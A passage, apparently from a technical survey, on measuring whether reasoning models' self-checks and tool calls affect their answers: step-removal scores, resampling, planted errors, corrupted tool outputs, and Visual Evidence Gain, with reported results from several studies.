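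The share of steps that count as causal depends heavily on the threshold. Thinking Machines' *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a code recipe for recomputing the score on three models, gives as the main finding that only about 2% of steps are truly causal. That is close to the 2.3% of steps that scored above 0.7 for a small distilled DeepSeek model on AIME problems. At a threshold of 0.005, more than 40% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on MATH had some effect.

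A step can also score low for reasons other than being useless. The question stays in the prompt, so a strong model may be able to answer an easy problem whatever the trace contains. Early in a long solution, the model may be unable to reach y* with or without the step, so both probabilities are close to zero even if later work depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

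To test the low-scoring steps together, Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy stayed mostly the same, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps lowered it quickly. This is stronger evidence than the individual scores, because two checks that can replace each other may each score low. But the remaining half may often have included a statement of the answer, which the model could copy.

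They also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces shortened in this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average output fell by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper incorrectly describes this as a 66% reduction.

### What the absolute value hides

Suppose one recheck raises the probability of y* from 0.3 to 0.9 and another lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3. Both get the same score because the formula uses absolute values. Zhao and colleagues chose this to measure how much the model uses a step, whether the step helps or harms.

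To find out whether checks raise accuracy, a tester should keep the signs and replace y* with the correct answer, because y* may be wrong.

### Corrupting the working and leaving the check

In the self-verification test described earlier, Zhao and colleagues corrupt the working and leave a correct check alone. If the model then gives the check's answer, the result doesn't show whether it followed the check or redid the sum from the question.

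A tester could separate these explanations by putting a different wrong number in the check. If the earlier lines lead to 379 and the check leads to 372, a final answer of 379 means the model followed the earlier lines, 372 means it followed the check, and the correct answer, 369, means it solved the problem again or corrected the errors.

Zhao and colleagues also asked whether a model that ignores a correct check could have used it. They took cases in which the model answered wrongly despite a correct check whose sentences all scored below 0.005. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations on high-scoring steps and on steps that scored zero, and added that difference to the activations for the check. Adding it at the best-performing layer produced the right answer in about 51% of the cases.

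This suggests that the information in the check was available to the model, but part of the 51% may be unrelated to the check. In a related experiment, the researchers took wrong answers caused by one altered step and added a vector meant to make the model disregard that step. Adding a random vector of the same size instead corrected 21% to 77% of those answers, depending on the model and benchmark. Some wrong answers are apparently so unstable that almost any disturbance can change them.

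### Resampling from before a sentence

The True-Thinking Score forces an answer right after the step, so it can't detect a sentence that matters by changing what the model writes next. Deleting "let me try this another way" may hardly affect a forced answer, even if the new method would have exposed a mistake. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this kind of effect with a method they call counterfactual importance:

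1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and have the model finish it 100 times.
2. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model finish it 100 times, writing a new sentence there each time.
3. From the second set, keep only the runs whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a similarity below 0.8 (where 1 means identical) counts as different.
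4. Compare the final answers in the two sets using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

Suppose the sentence is "Wait, let me double-check that", written after a first answer of 359. With the sentence in place, 80 of 100 runs end at 369 and 20 at 359. When the model restarts from before the sentence, 40 runs begin with a similar sentence anyway and 60 do something else. Of those 60, 15 end at 369 and 45 at 359. The importance of the sentence is

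0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.80) + 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.20) = 0.70

If the tester kept the 40 similar runs, and 80% of them ended at 369, then 47% of the second set would end at 369 and the KL divergence would fall to 0.27. Without the filter, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would seem unimportant. Like the True-Thinking Score, the KL divergence doesn't show whether the sentence helped, so the tester should also report the two accuracies, here 80% and 25%.

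Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each. When they forced an answer after every sentence, computation sentences changed the answers most. With resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", affected the answers more than computation sentences did. This is probably because a plan often determines which calculations follow, so restarting just before a calculation produces much the same one.

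Self-checking sentences, such as "Let me verify" followed by a repeated calculation and "Correct", had lower importance, so in these traces deciding to reconsider seems to have affected the answer more than carrying out a check. But the self-checking sentences ranked high in the attention they received from certain components of the model that draw heavily on a few earlier sentences. Strong attention to a check therefore doesn't show that the check changes the answer.

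One trace shows why forcing an answer can miss an important recheck. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for 20, which is wrong, when it decided to convert the number to decimal first. That sentence sharply raised the share of runs that ended at the right answer, 19, but an answer forced right after it was still wrong.

The evidence on checks is limited. Bogdan and colleagues left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of runs gave the same answer, which probably excluded many late confirmations. Those would have scored close to zero, because the answers barely varied by then. Estimates are also noisy when few of the new sentences differ from the original. A repeat on an 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results for planning and uncertainty, but it covered only the five most common kinds of sentence, which did not include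 self-checks.

### Recovering from planted errors

Testers can also put an error in an ordinary step and see whether the model's later reasoning corrects it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved.

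They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes:

- Two were meant to be harmless: a correct next step by another model, and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far.
- Two added noise: random characters, and an unrelated passage from Wikipedia.
- Three were misleading: a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a line of thought on another topic.

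The model then continued eight times, and the researchers counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right. Most models recovered from nearly every edit, though less well from early ones. The next table shows accuracy on the logic problems when the researchers inserted several wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning.

| Model | 1 wrong step (%) | 3 wrong steps (%) | 5 wrong steps (%) |
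|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 89.4 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

Recovery depends more on which model continues the trace than on which model started it. When QwQ-32B took over an edited trace from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered on 97.1% of problems. The small model recovered on only 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B, close to its 65.3% on its own traces. Some of the small model's failures may be unrelated to the edits, since a weak model can solve a problem once and fail on the next attempt.

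These recovery rates don't necessarily contradict the finding that fewer than 2% of reflections correct an answer. Most of the first answers counted in that finding were already right, and the wrong ones came from problems the model found hard. In this test, the model could solve every problem, and another model had written the error. The test is good evidence that later reasoning can repair a planted mistake, but weaker evidence of how often a model repairs its own mistakes.

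Von Recum and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt made up 15.3% of sentences in unedited traces. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead lowered the share to 7.6% in the text that followed, and it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit. This fits the idea that doubt helps models recover, but paraphrasing also changes much else about the text.

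Adding "Wait" right after an edit tests the idea more directly. On the logic problems, it raised recovery by 20.5 points after an early switch to an unrelated topic. It raised recovery by less than one point after a wrong step, because models already recovered from most wrong steps and had little room to improve. Recovery also made the output longer. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more text than in their original traces, and the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much.

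### Why RFEval scores are not recovery rates

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) put a longer piece of flawed reasoning at the start of the trace. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument for a specific wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. Twelve open models then continued from this argument as if it were their own.

RFEval tests for faithfulness, meaning that the stated reasoning matches and influences the answer. A case passes if the output is coherent both with and without the planted argument, and if the argument changes the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. An output that switches to another answer partway through counts as coherent only if it identifies what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. The test includes only cases in which the planted argument disagreed with the model's original conclusion.

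Overall, 49.7% of cases failed, mostly because the output became incoherent after the planted argument. Pass rates ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and from 24.2% on code to 70.2% on legal questions.

A model passes if it follows the flaw consistently to a wrong answer and fails if it silently returns to the right one. Under the paper's formula, it also fails if it explicitly rejects the flaw and gives its original answer, because neither conclusion has changed. A model that recovers well from flaws can therefore get a low score.

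Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards favour correct answers over coherent reasoning. But the drop doesn't show that the models' checks became less effective, because scores would also fall if the training made the models better at returning to the right answer.

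### Questions without a single right answer

Planted reasoning has a much larger effect when a question has no fixed answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of the 50 questions, one item, such as Einstein, appeared in nearly every list. They then started the model's reasoning with a sentence that gave a reason to avoid that item. The share of lists that included it fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason given.

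A model given a wrong step in a sum can redo the sum, but it can't calculate whether Einstein belongs on the list. Tests on mathematics problems may therefore underestimate how much a step matters in more open tasks. The edits also differ because the sentence about Einstein was an instruction, whereas a wrong step in a sum is only a false result.

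## Switching the tool off or corrupting its results for a whole run

Unlike editing a reasoning step, changing a tool result leaves the model's own text intact, because a tester can make the change in the software that connects the model to the tool. The simplest tests intervene for a whole run. In tool removal, the same model solves the same problems with and without the tool. In whole-run corruption, the model keeps the tool, but the tester replaces every result with a wrong or irrelevant one.

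### What each run changes

Removing the tool measures the net gain from having it, if the same model does both runs. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, used reinforcement learning to train models on Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. The model trained with a calculator solved 56.6% of new puzzles in a single attempt, compared with 50.6% for the model trained without one. The gap includes the effects of everything the two models learned differently, so it doesn't show how well the first model would do without its calculator.

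Removing the tool usually changes the prompt too. Wang and colleagues replaced each model's own instructions, which describe the tool, with a short general request to reason step by step. Some of the difference between the runs with and without the tool may come from the new instructions.

Corrupting the tool's results leaves the prompt unchanged. Wang and colleagues corrupt the results during the run, so the model reads each false result and decides what to do next. They do this because, if false results were pasted into a finished trace, the model's old reasoning would still contain facts it had learned from the real ones. The measured effect therefore includes the model's reactions, such as calling the tool again.

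Comparing true results with false ones doesn't show what the true results are worth. As in the calculator trial by Zhang and colleagues, the gap combines the loss of the tool's help with the harm done by the false results. To separate these, the tester needs a third run, or arm, in which the model makes its calls as usual but no information comes back:

value of true results = accuracy with true results − accuracy with no information

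harm of false results = accuracy with no information − accuracy with false results

In the calculator trial, the true results were worth 31 points and the false ones cost 38.

### Six image models

Wang and colleagues allowed each of their six image models 12 tool calls per question. In the corrupted runs, every call returned a random crop the same size as the real one. The table shows the results on V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large images.

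| Model | No tool (%) | Real crops (%) | Random crops (%) | Calls per question, real crops | Calls per question, random crops | Runs reaching the call limit, random crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 50.3 |
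| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 84.8 |

Corrupting the tool's results barely changed the scores of DeepEyes and Thyme on V* or the other four benchmarks, but probably for different reasons. Thyme made only about 19 calls across all of V*, so at most about 19 of its 191 runs received a false image. Its score fell by two questions. Two out of 19 could be a real effect, but it would be hard to see in an average over 191 questions. Testers should therefore report how many runs received a corrupted result.

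Thyme also scored 3.0 points higher with the tool than without it, and 2.0 of those points remained when the crops were random. Since the model rarely called the tool, the change in instructions may explain much of that gain.

DeepEyes called the tool about once per question, so the false images reached most of its runs, yet its score changed by only one question. One reason may be that its real crops were often useless too, so replacing those crops removed no useful information. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had another model judge whether each crop showed the object in question. Only 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers on V* came with a crop that did.

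Pixel Reasoner shows why one benchmark isn't enough. Random crops lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points on V*, but on MME-RealWorld-Lite its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 49.3%, below the 54.4% it scored without the tool. The model therefore does use the images on some kinds of question.

On V*, the other three models scored far lower with corrupted tool results than with no tool. Repeating the corrupted runs with new random seeds gave 22.5% to 24.6% for Mini-o3 and 38.2% to 46.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B. The drop is therefore not a chance result of one run, though differences of a few points between models mean little.

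### Runs that never finish

Mini-o3 often detected that a random crop was not the one it had requested. In one trace, it wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove it was looking for, and selected a new area. The next crop was random too. Because the model kept requesting new crops, 84.8% of its runs reached the limit. Wang and colleagues score a run that ends without an answer as wrong, so a model that rejects every false image can get the same score as one that accepts them all.

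To separate the two, they repeated the random-crop test on V*, and when the model reached the limit, they told it that it had no more calls and must answer immediately. This forced answer keeps the false images in the trace and removes only the failures caused by a missing answer.

| Model | No tool (%) | Real crops (%) | Random crops (%) | Random crops, forced answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
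| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

Forcing an answer recovered 70% of the loss for Qwen3-VL-8B and 65% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only 20% for Mini-o3. So most of the loss in the two Qwen models came from unfinished runs.

Wang and colleagues consider the remaining loss consistent with missing visual evidence, but allow that other reactions may contribute. The no-tool scores suggest that missing evidence explains less than half of it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 6.9 points lower without crops than with real ones, but 18.1 points lower with random crops and a forced answer. About 11 points must come from something else, such as misleading crops, a trace full of failed attempts, or the sudden demand for an answer. For Mini-o3, missing evidence likewise leaves about 46 of the remaining 51 points unexplained.

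The type of corruption also affected the scores. When every returned image was plain black, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, about twice its score with random crops. In one example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original picture. Mini-o3 kept retrying and scored 13.6%, worse than with random crops. A black image contains no information, but a model can still use up its whole run retrying, so the no-information arm also needs the forced-answer control.

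### Changed reasoning, unchanged answers

Hou and colleagues corrupted every image the tool returned on V* and recorded what changed in the trace. They did this in four ways: masking the image, replacing it with noise, replacing it with a random crop that didn't overlap the original, and removing it. They tested DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and their own model, CodeV, which they had trained with rewards for both correct answers and crops that show relevant objects. The table gives the range over the four kinds of corruption.

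| Model | Reasoning changed (% of questions) | Later tool calls changed (%) | Answer changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 2.6–6.3 | 0.0–0.5 | 4.7–5.8 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 16.8–39.7 | 2.6–18.3 | 1.0–4.2 |
| CodeV | 79.2–90.1 | 24.1–50.8 | 8.0–9.6 |

DeepEyes wrote the same reasoning in over 93% of cases when no image came back. This is much better evidence that it ignores its crops than unchanged accuracy is, because a model that had detected the missing image would probably have written something different. Wang and colleagues give an example where DeepEyes received an image of pure noise and wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material".

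CodeV changed its reasoning in most cases and its answer in fewer than one in ten. Hou and colleagues found that it often stopped using the crops and reasoned from text or answered directly. They conclude that CodeV relies on its tool results. The changes in reasoning support that, but the answers mostly didn't depend on the images. Hou and colleagues report only how many answers changed, not how many went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They also don't report how often answers change when the same question is rerun with real images, so the 5% answer-change rate for DeepEyes may be no more than random variation.

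### The same loop with nothing coming back

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used agents that search a small collection of Wikipedia text, read the results and answer within eight steps. As in their calculator trial, the three arms differed only in whether the tool returned the requested passage, an unrelated passage or no evidence.

HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one page. Answers are scored here by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. In FEVER, the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and the score is its accuracy.

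| Task | Model | True results | No information | False results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

In every row, the agent did worse with false results than with no results. Without the middle column, GPT-4o's 63-point gap between true and false results would overstate how much search helped. True results raised its score by only 13 points over no information, and false results lowered it by 50.

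The passages didn't have to be absurd to lower the score. When Qwen2.5-7B received passages about related topics that didn't contain the answer, it scored 9.5, well below its 22.3 with no information. A better search engine raised its score with true results to 54.9 and left the other two arms almost unchanged. When only the first search returned a false passage, the harm was smaller and the model scored 39.1, so whole-run corruption is a poor guide to the damage from one bad result.

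Zhang and colleagues had no forced-answer control, and their false-results arm probably needed one. With false passages, GPT-4o took an average of 7.81 steps out of a maximum of 8. The FEVER scores of 11.0% and 3.1% are far below chance, which suggests that many runs ended without a usable verdict. An agent that ran out of steps would score the same as one that believed a false passage, so the low scores alone don't show that the agents trusted the passages.

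The no-information arm isn't a pure measure of what the model knows, either. Qwen2.5-7B answered 60 of 300 HotpotQA questions correctly in that arm and 73 when asked directly, outside the search loop. Searching in vain seems to have made it miss a few questions it could otherwise answer. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 2.9 may partly reflect the same problem.

### Counting the false answers that get through

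Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model gave the planted false answer or failed in some other way, so the tester chooses the false answer in advance and counts how often the model gives it as its final answer. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, did this with 14 models and three tools: web search, a code executor, and a sub-agent, which is another language model that summarises documents for the main one.

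They define two rates. When a tool returns false content, the adoption rate is the share of runs in which the final answer uses it. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For web search, they chose a false answer to each of 418 factual questions and had another model rewrite the search results to fit it.

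| Tool | Accuracy without the tool (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

These figures are averages over the models, for false content chosen to be fairly plausible. In web search, the false answer was a real value that was once correct or easy to confuse with the correct one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. When it was an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, adoption in web search fell to 12.6%. So models do filter results to some extent, mostly by whether they look possible. On a subset of the search questions, four larger commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted roughly half of the plausible false answers and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%.

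A high adoption rate isn't always a fault. Search tools are meant to supply facts models don't know, and a model with no other source has little reason to doubt a plausible page. Even overriding its own memory can be sensible if the model has reason to think that memory is out of date. But several models also gave up facts that can't change. All 14 knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named the monkey Albert II after reading corrupted search results. Adopting a wrong result is even more clearly a fault in arithmetic, because the right answer is fixed and the model can work it out again.

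Some models worked out the correct value and then gave the tool's number anyway. Among runs in which a thinking version of Qwen3-30B adopted a false code result, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and stated the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the shares were 96.0% and 64.2%. When the reasoning included both the doubt and the correct value, the model had in a sense checked the result, but the check didn't decide the answer. Across web search and code, only 4.2% of final answers in runs that adopted a false result warned the user.

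### Use, neglect and checking

A model that adopts a false result is using its tool, but it either isn't checking the result or isn't acting on the check. A model that keeps its answer is harder to interpret. It may have rejected the false result for good reason, or it may never take any notice of results. The three arms, together with the adoption rate, can tell these apart:

| Behaviour | True results compared with no information | False results compared with no information | False value in the final answer |
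|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores results | Same accuracy | Same accuracy | Rarely |
| Accepts results without checking | Higher | Lower | Often |
| Checks results and rejects bad ones | Higher | About the same | Rarely |
| Retries until the run ends | Higher | Lower, mostly recovered by a forced answer | Rarely |

With corrupted runs alone, a model that ignores its tool looks the same as one that checks the tool's results, because in both cases accuracy holds up and the false value stays out of the answer. Runs with true results distinguish the two, since a model that ignores its tool gains nothing from it. DeepEyes fits the first row, and the two Qwen image models come closest to the last. CodeV may fit the third, but this is uncertain without accuracy scores for its corrupted runs.

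The comparison works only on problems that the model often fails without the tool. If it solves 98% of them alone, true results can't raise its accuracy much, and a model that checks carefully will look like one that ignores the tool's results. Changes in the reasoning after a false result can help distinguish the two, although the Qwen3 traces show that a model can object to a result in its reasoning and still adopt it.

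### Replacing a program's output

When a model checks its mathematics with code, the tester lets the code run normally and replaces the output before it enters the trace. If the corruption starts at the first call, it will also affect code that calculates the first answer, and the test will measure reliance on code in general. To test only the checks, the tester should leave results alone until the model has stated its first answer, then corrupt every later result.

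Suppose the model has reached 369 in the pencil problem and runs `print(17 * 24 - 39)`. The tester can replace the output with three kinds of substitute.

**A plausible wrong value.** Yang and colleagues multiply or divide each printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reverse the sign in half of the problems. A factor of 1.07 would turn 369 into 394.83, or −394.83 with the sign reversed. A model could reject either number without redoing the sum, because the school can't have a fractional or negative number of pencils. Zhang and colleagues shift whole numbers by about 10% and keep them whole, which would turn 369 into about 406. If the program prints several numbers, altering each one separately can make them inconsistent. Running the model's own program with one input changed can avoid this. With 18 boxes instead of 17, it would print a total of 432 and a remainder of 393, which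 are consistent.

The false value also has to stay the same if the model checks again. Zhang and colleagues store one false value for each expression. But a model may write a different program for the same quantity, so it is safer to replace every 369 in the tool's outputs with the same false number. If the check prints "True" or "False" instead of a number, the tester swaps one for the other.

The simplest no-information arm replaces the tool's output with an **empty string**, but this has two problems. A Python program prints nothing if its author forgot the print command, so the model may assume it made this mistake and run the code again. The more serious problem is that a program such as `assert 17 * 24 - 39 == 369` prints nothing when the check succeeds. An empty output is then a confirmation, and the tester should count such cases separately.

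If the tool is made to return an error, a message about an undefined name encourages the model to repair its code, possibly over many attempts. A message that the interpreter is unavailable gives the model nothing to fix, so it comes closer to providing no information. If accuracy differs between the empty and error arms, the wording of the failure is affecting the answers, and neither arm alone is a reliable baseline.

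False output needs to come back through the tool, because pasting it into the question can produce a very different result. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false code output as a tool result, from the user, or under a heading for background information. The models adopted it in 40.2% of cases as a tool result, 1.8% when it came from the user and 3.8% under the heading. The three set-ups also differed in whether the model could call a tool, so the source of the output may not fully explain the gap.

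A false value tests only half of what a check is for. Seen from inside the trace, a right answer contradicted by a false output looks the same as a wrong answer contradicted by a true one:

| What the model does when the numbers disagree | Own answer 359, program prints 369 | Own answer 369, program prints 393 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the program's number | Right | Wrong |
| Keeps its own number | Wrong | Right |
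| Works the sum out again and follows the result | Right | Right |

A model that never revises its first answer would pass a corruption test perfectly, so the tester needs to try both true results on problems where the first answer was wrong and false results on problems where it was right. Only a model that does well in both cases is using the tool to verify.

Yang and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on false code output. Their 300 problems each contained one operation, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of them without the tool, but adopted the false output on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B was about as accurate without the tool (93.0%), but adopted the false output on only 4.7% of such problems. Averages over all the false outputs understate how often models adopt plausible ones, because the models rejected outputs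 with a reversed sign more often. When the sign was correct, they adopted about half of the false outputs, even on problems they could solve alone.

On GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with awkward numbers, the average override rate was 21.4%. Asking six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered their adoption of false results on the arithmetic problems from 40.2% to 30.4%, and their accuracy with true results stayed at almost 100%. Some of the failure to check is therefore a habit that a prompt can change, but most of it remained.

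These were general-purpose models solving short problems. The rest of the evidence on whole-run corruption comes from image, search and question-answering tools and one small calculator trial. None of this evidence covers a model like ReTool's, which learned to solve competition mathematics with a code interpreter through rewards for the final answer. Such a model might handle false output better because it has more practice combining code with reasoning.

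There is also reason to expect the opposite, because of how Xu and Wang trained their Countdown model. Before reinforcement learning, they gave it example solutions with calculator calls inserted. The calls exposed mistakes in wrong solutions and confirmed right ones, so the calculator was correct whenever it disagreed with the model's working in these examples. It also worked correctly during reinforcement learning. A model trained this way would probably learn to take the tool's number in any conflict, which would make it good at correcting 359 to 369 and just as ready to replace 369 with 393.

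## Testing one tool call at a time

Corrupting every result in a run shows whether a model depends on its tool, but not which calls mattered. One image crop might determine the answer while three others in the same run have no effect. To find the ones that matter, a tester can compare the answers the model would give just before and just after each call.

### Forcing an answer before and after

1. Run the model with its tool and save the whole trace.
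2. Cut the trace just before a call and force an answer.
3. Cut it again just after the tool's result comes back and force an answer with the same wording.
4. Compare both answers with the correct one, and repeat this for every call in the trace.

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for 15,782 calls by an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B. The agent alternates between writing a thought and calling one of six image tools, which read text, detect objects, detect small objects, outline objects, crop the picture or estimate depth. The questions came from five benchmarks: V*, two versions of HR-Bench, MME-RealWorld-Lite and CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial relations. At each cut, the researchers told the model to choose one option letter using the information it had so far, and limited its output to one token. They kept these forced answers out of the actual run, so the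 answers did not affect its later steps.

*TACO* (2026), a training method that rewards a model for the difference between the two forced answers, makes the second cut later, after the model has written its next passage of reasoning. This lets the model work with the tool's result before answering, but the difference then includes the value of the extra reasoning.

### Helpful calls and the harmful ones that cancel them

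| Forced answer before and after the call | Share of calls | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 11.8% | 1,860 |
| Right, then wrong | 9.9% | 1,560 |
| Right both times or wrong both times | 78.3% | 12,360 |

The net effect is 11.8 − 9.9 = 1.9 points per call, or about 300 extra right answers over all the calls. Counting only the helpful calls would make the gain look six times as large. In a somewhat different set of 11,596 calls from the same benchmarks, only 5.5% turned a wrong forced answer right in a run that also ended right. If the two sets are comparable, about half of the helpful calls occurred in runs that failed anyway.

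The agent averaged 2.73 calls per question, so together the calls moved the forced answers by about 5 points per question. That figure isn't the tools' contribution to final accuracy, because the answer can also change between calls as the model reasons.

A tester would also see nearly equal rates of help and harm if the tool results carried no information. A model undecided between two answers may switch whenever new text enters the trace, and about as many switches would help as harm. Liu, Song and colleagues didn't include a useless result for comparison, so this remains a possible explanation for their figures.

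Their evidence that most calls were idle is stronger, because it comes from final answers. They trained a small classifier, ToolGate, to use the trace and the pending call to skip calls that seemed unlikely to help. It cut the agent's calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question, and average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.5%. A version trained on questions from other benchmarks cut calls by a similar amount and reached 71.2%. However, a classifier given only the name of the tool in the pending call reached 72.1%. Many of the unhelpful calls therefore came from particular tools that rarely helped this agent, regardless of when it called them.

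Some of the harm came from the agent accepting wrong tool outputs. Another model judged a sample of outputs against the pictures. In 309 calls, the output was wrong but the agent's answer before the call was right. The answer then became wrong in 43 of these calls (13.9%). This is a rough estimate, because the judging model disagreed with itself on 35% of the sample when run twice. A cleaner experiment used pictures in which an object was plainly present. When a message reported that the tool had detected the object, the model gave a probability of 0.99 that it was visible. When the message reported no detection, the probability was 0.14, or 0.46 if the prompt told the model to distrust results that contradicted the picture.

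### Visual Evidence Gain

Wang and colleagues add the missing comparison. Their Visual Evidence Gain measures how much one returned image moves the model towards the right option, beyond what an irrelevant image would do. It starts from the model's probabilities for the option letters, rescaled to add up to 1. The gap is

g = P(right option) − P(strongest wrong option)

The gap runs from −1, when the model is certain of a wrong option, to 1, when it is certain of the right one. The tester measures it before the call, after the real crop, and after a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same picture. The call itself and all the text before it stay the same. Then

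gain from the call = g(real crop) − g(before)

gain from an irrelevant crop = g(irrelevant crop) − g(before)

Visual Evidence Gain = g(real crop) − g(irrelevant crop)

The last line is the difference between the other two, so g(before) cancels. Wang and colleagues average this difference over three random crops for each call.

Suppose a question asks for the colour of a distant sign, and B is right. The probabilities here are invented:

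| | A | B | C | D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| After the real crop | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| After an irrelevant crop | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The call raised the gap by 0.85. An irrelevant crop would have raised it by 0.35, so the Visual Evidence Gain is 0.50. The forced answer changes from A to B with either crop. A before-and-after comparison would count this as a corrective call and attribute the new answer to the picture of the sign, although a picture of the pavement would also have changed it.

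Wang and colleagues measured three models on V*:

| Model | Gain from the call | Gain from an irrelevant crop | Visual Evidence Gain | Calls with almost no effect (below 0.01 either way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes's calls show the largest gain, but an irrelevant crop accounts for 87% of it. This agrees with DeepEyes's unchanged scores when every crop in a run was random. Wang and colleagues attribute the 0.359 to the act of calling, but it may also come from how they measure the gap. They ask for the pre-call answer at a point where DeepEyes would normally call its tool, so its probabilities there may be unusually poor. Visual Evidence Gain avoids this problem because it compares two answers at the same point.

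Mini-o3's average gain fell from 0.104 for the first call in a run to 0.070 for the second, 0.032 for the third and 0.011 for later ones. The share of calls that pushed the model away from the right option by more than 0.05 rose from 11% to 21%. An average over all its calls therefore understates the value of the early ones.

### Calls made when the model is already sure

A tool call can score near zero because the model has no room to improve. Wang and colleagues label a call saturated if the gap is above 0.95 before the call. Because the gap is computed using the correct answer, the model is both sure and right before a saturated call. A model that is sure of a wrong option still has plenty of room to improve.

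Saturation explains most of Qwen3-VL-8B's idle calls. The model was saturated before 64% of its calls, and the crops from those calls contributed about zero. In the other calls, the crops contributed 0.55 on average. The remedy for this model would be to call the tool less often, since it uses the crops well when it is not saturated.

DeepEyes has a different problem. Only 37% of its calls were saturated, and 73.5% of the first calls it made while unsaturated still had almost no effect. Reporting only average gains would hide this distinction.

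### Sorting runs into four groups

Wang and colleagues then sort each run as a whole, applying these rules in order:

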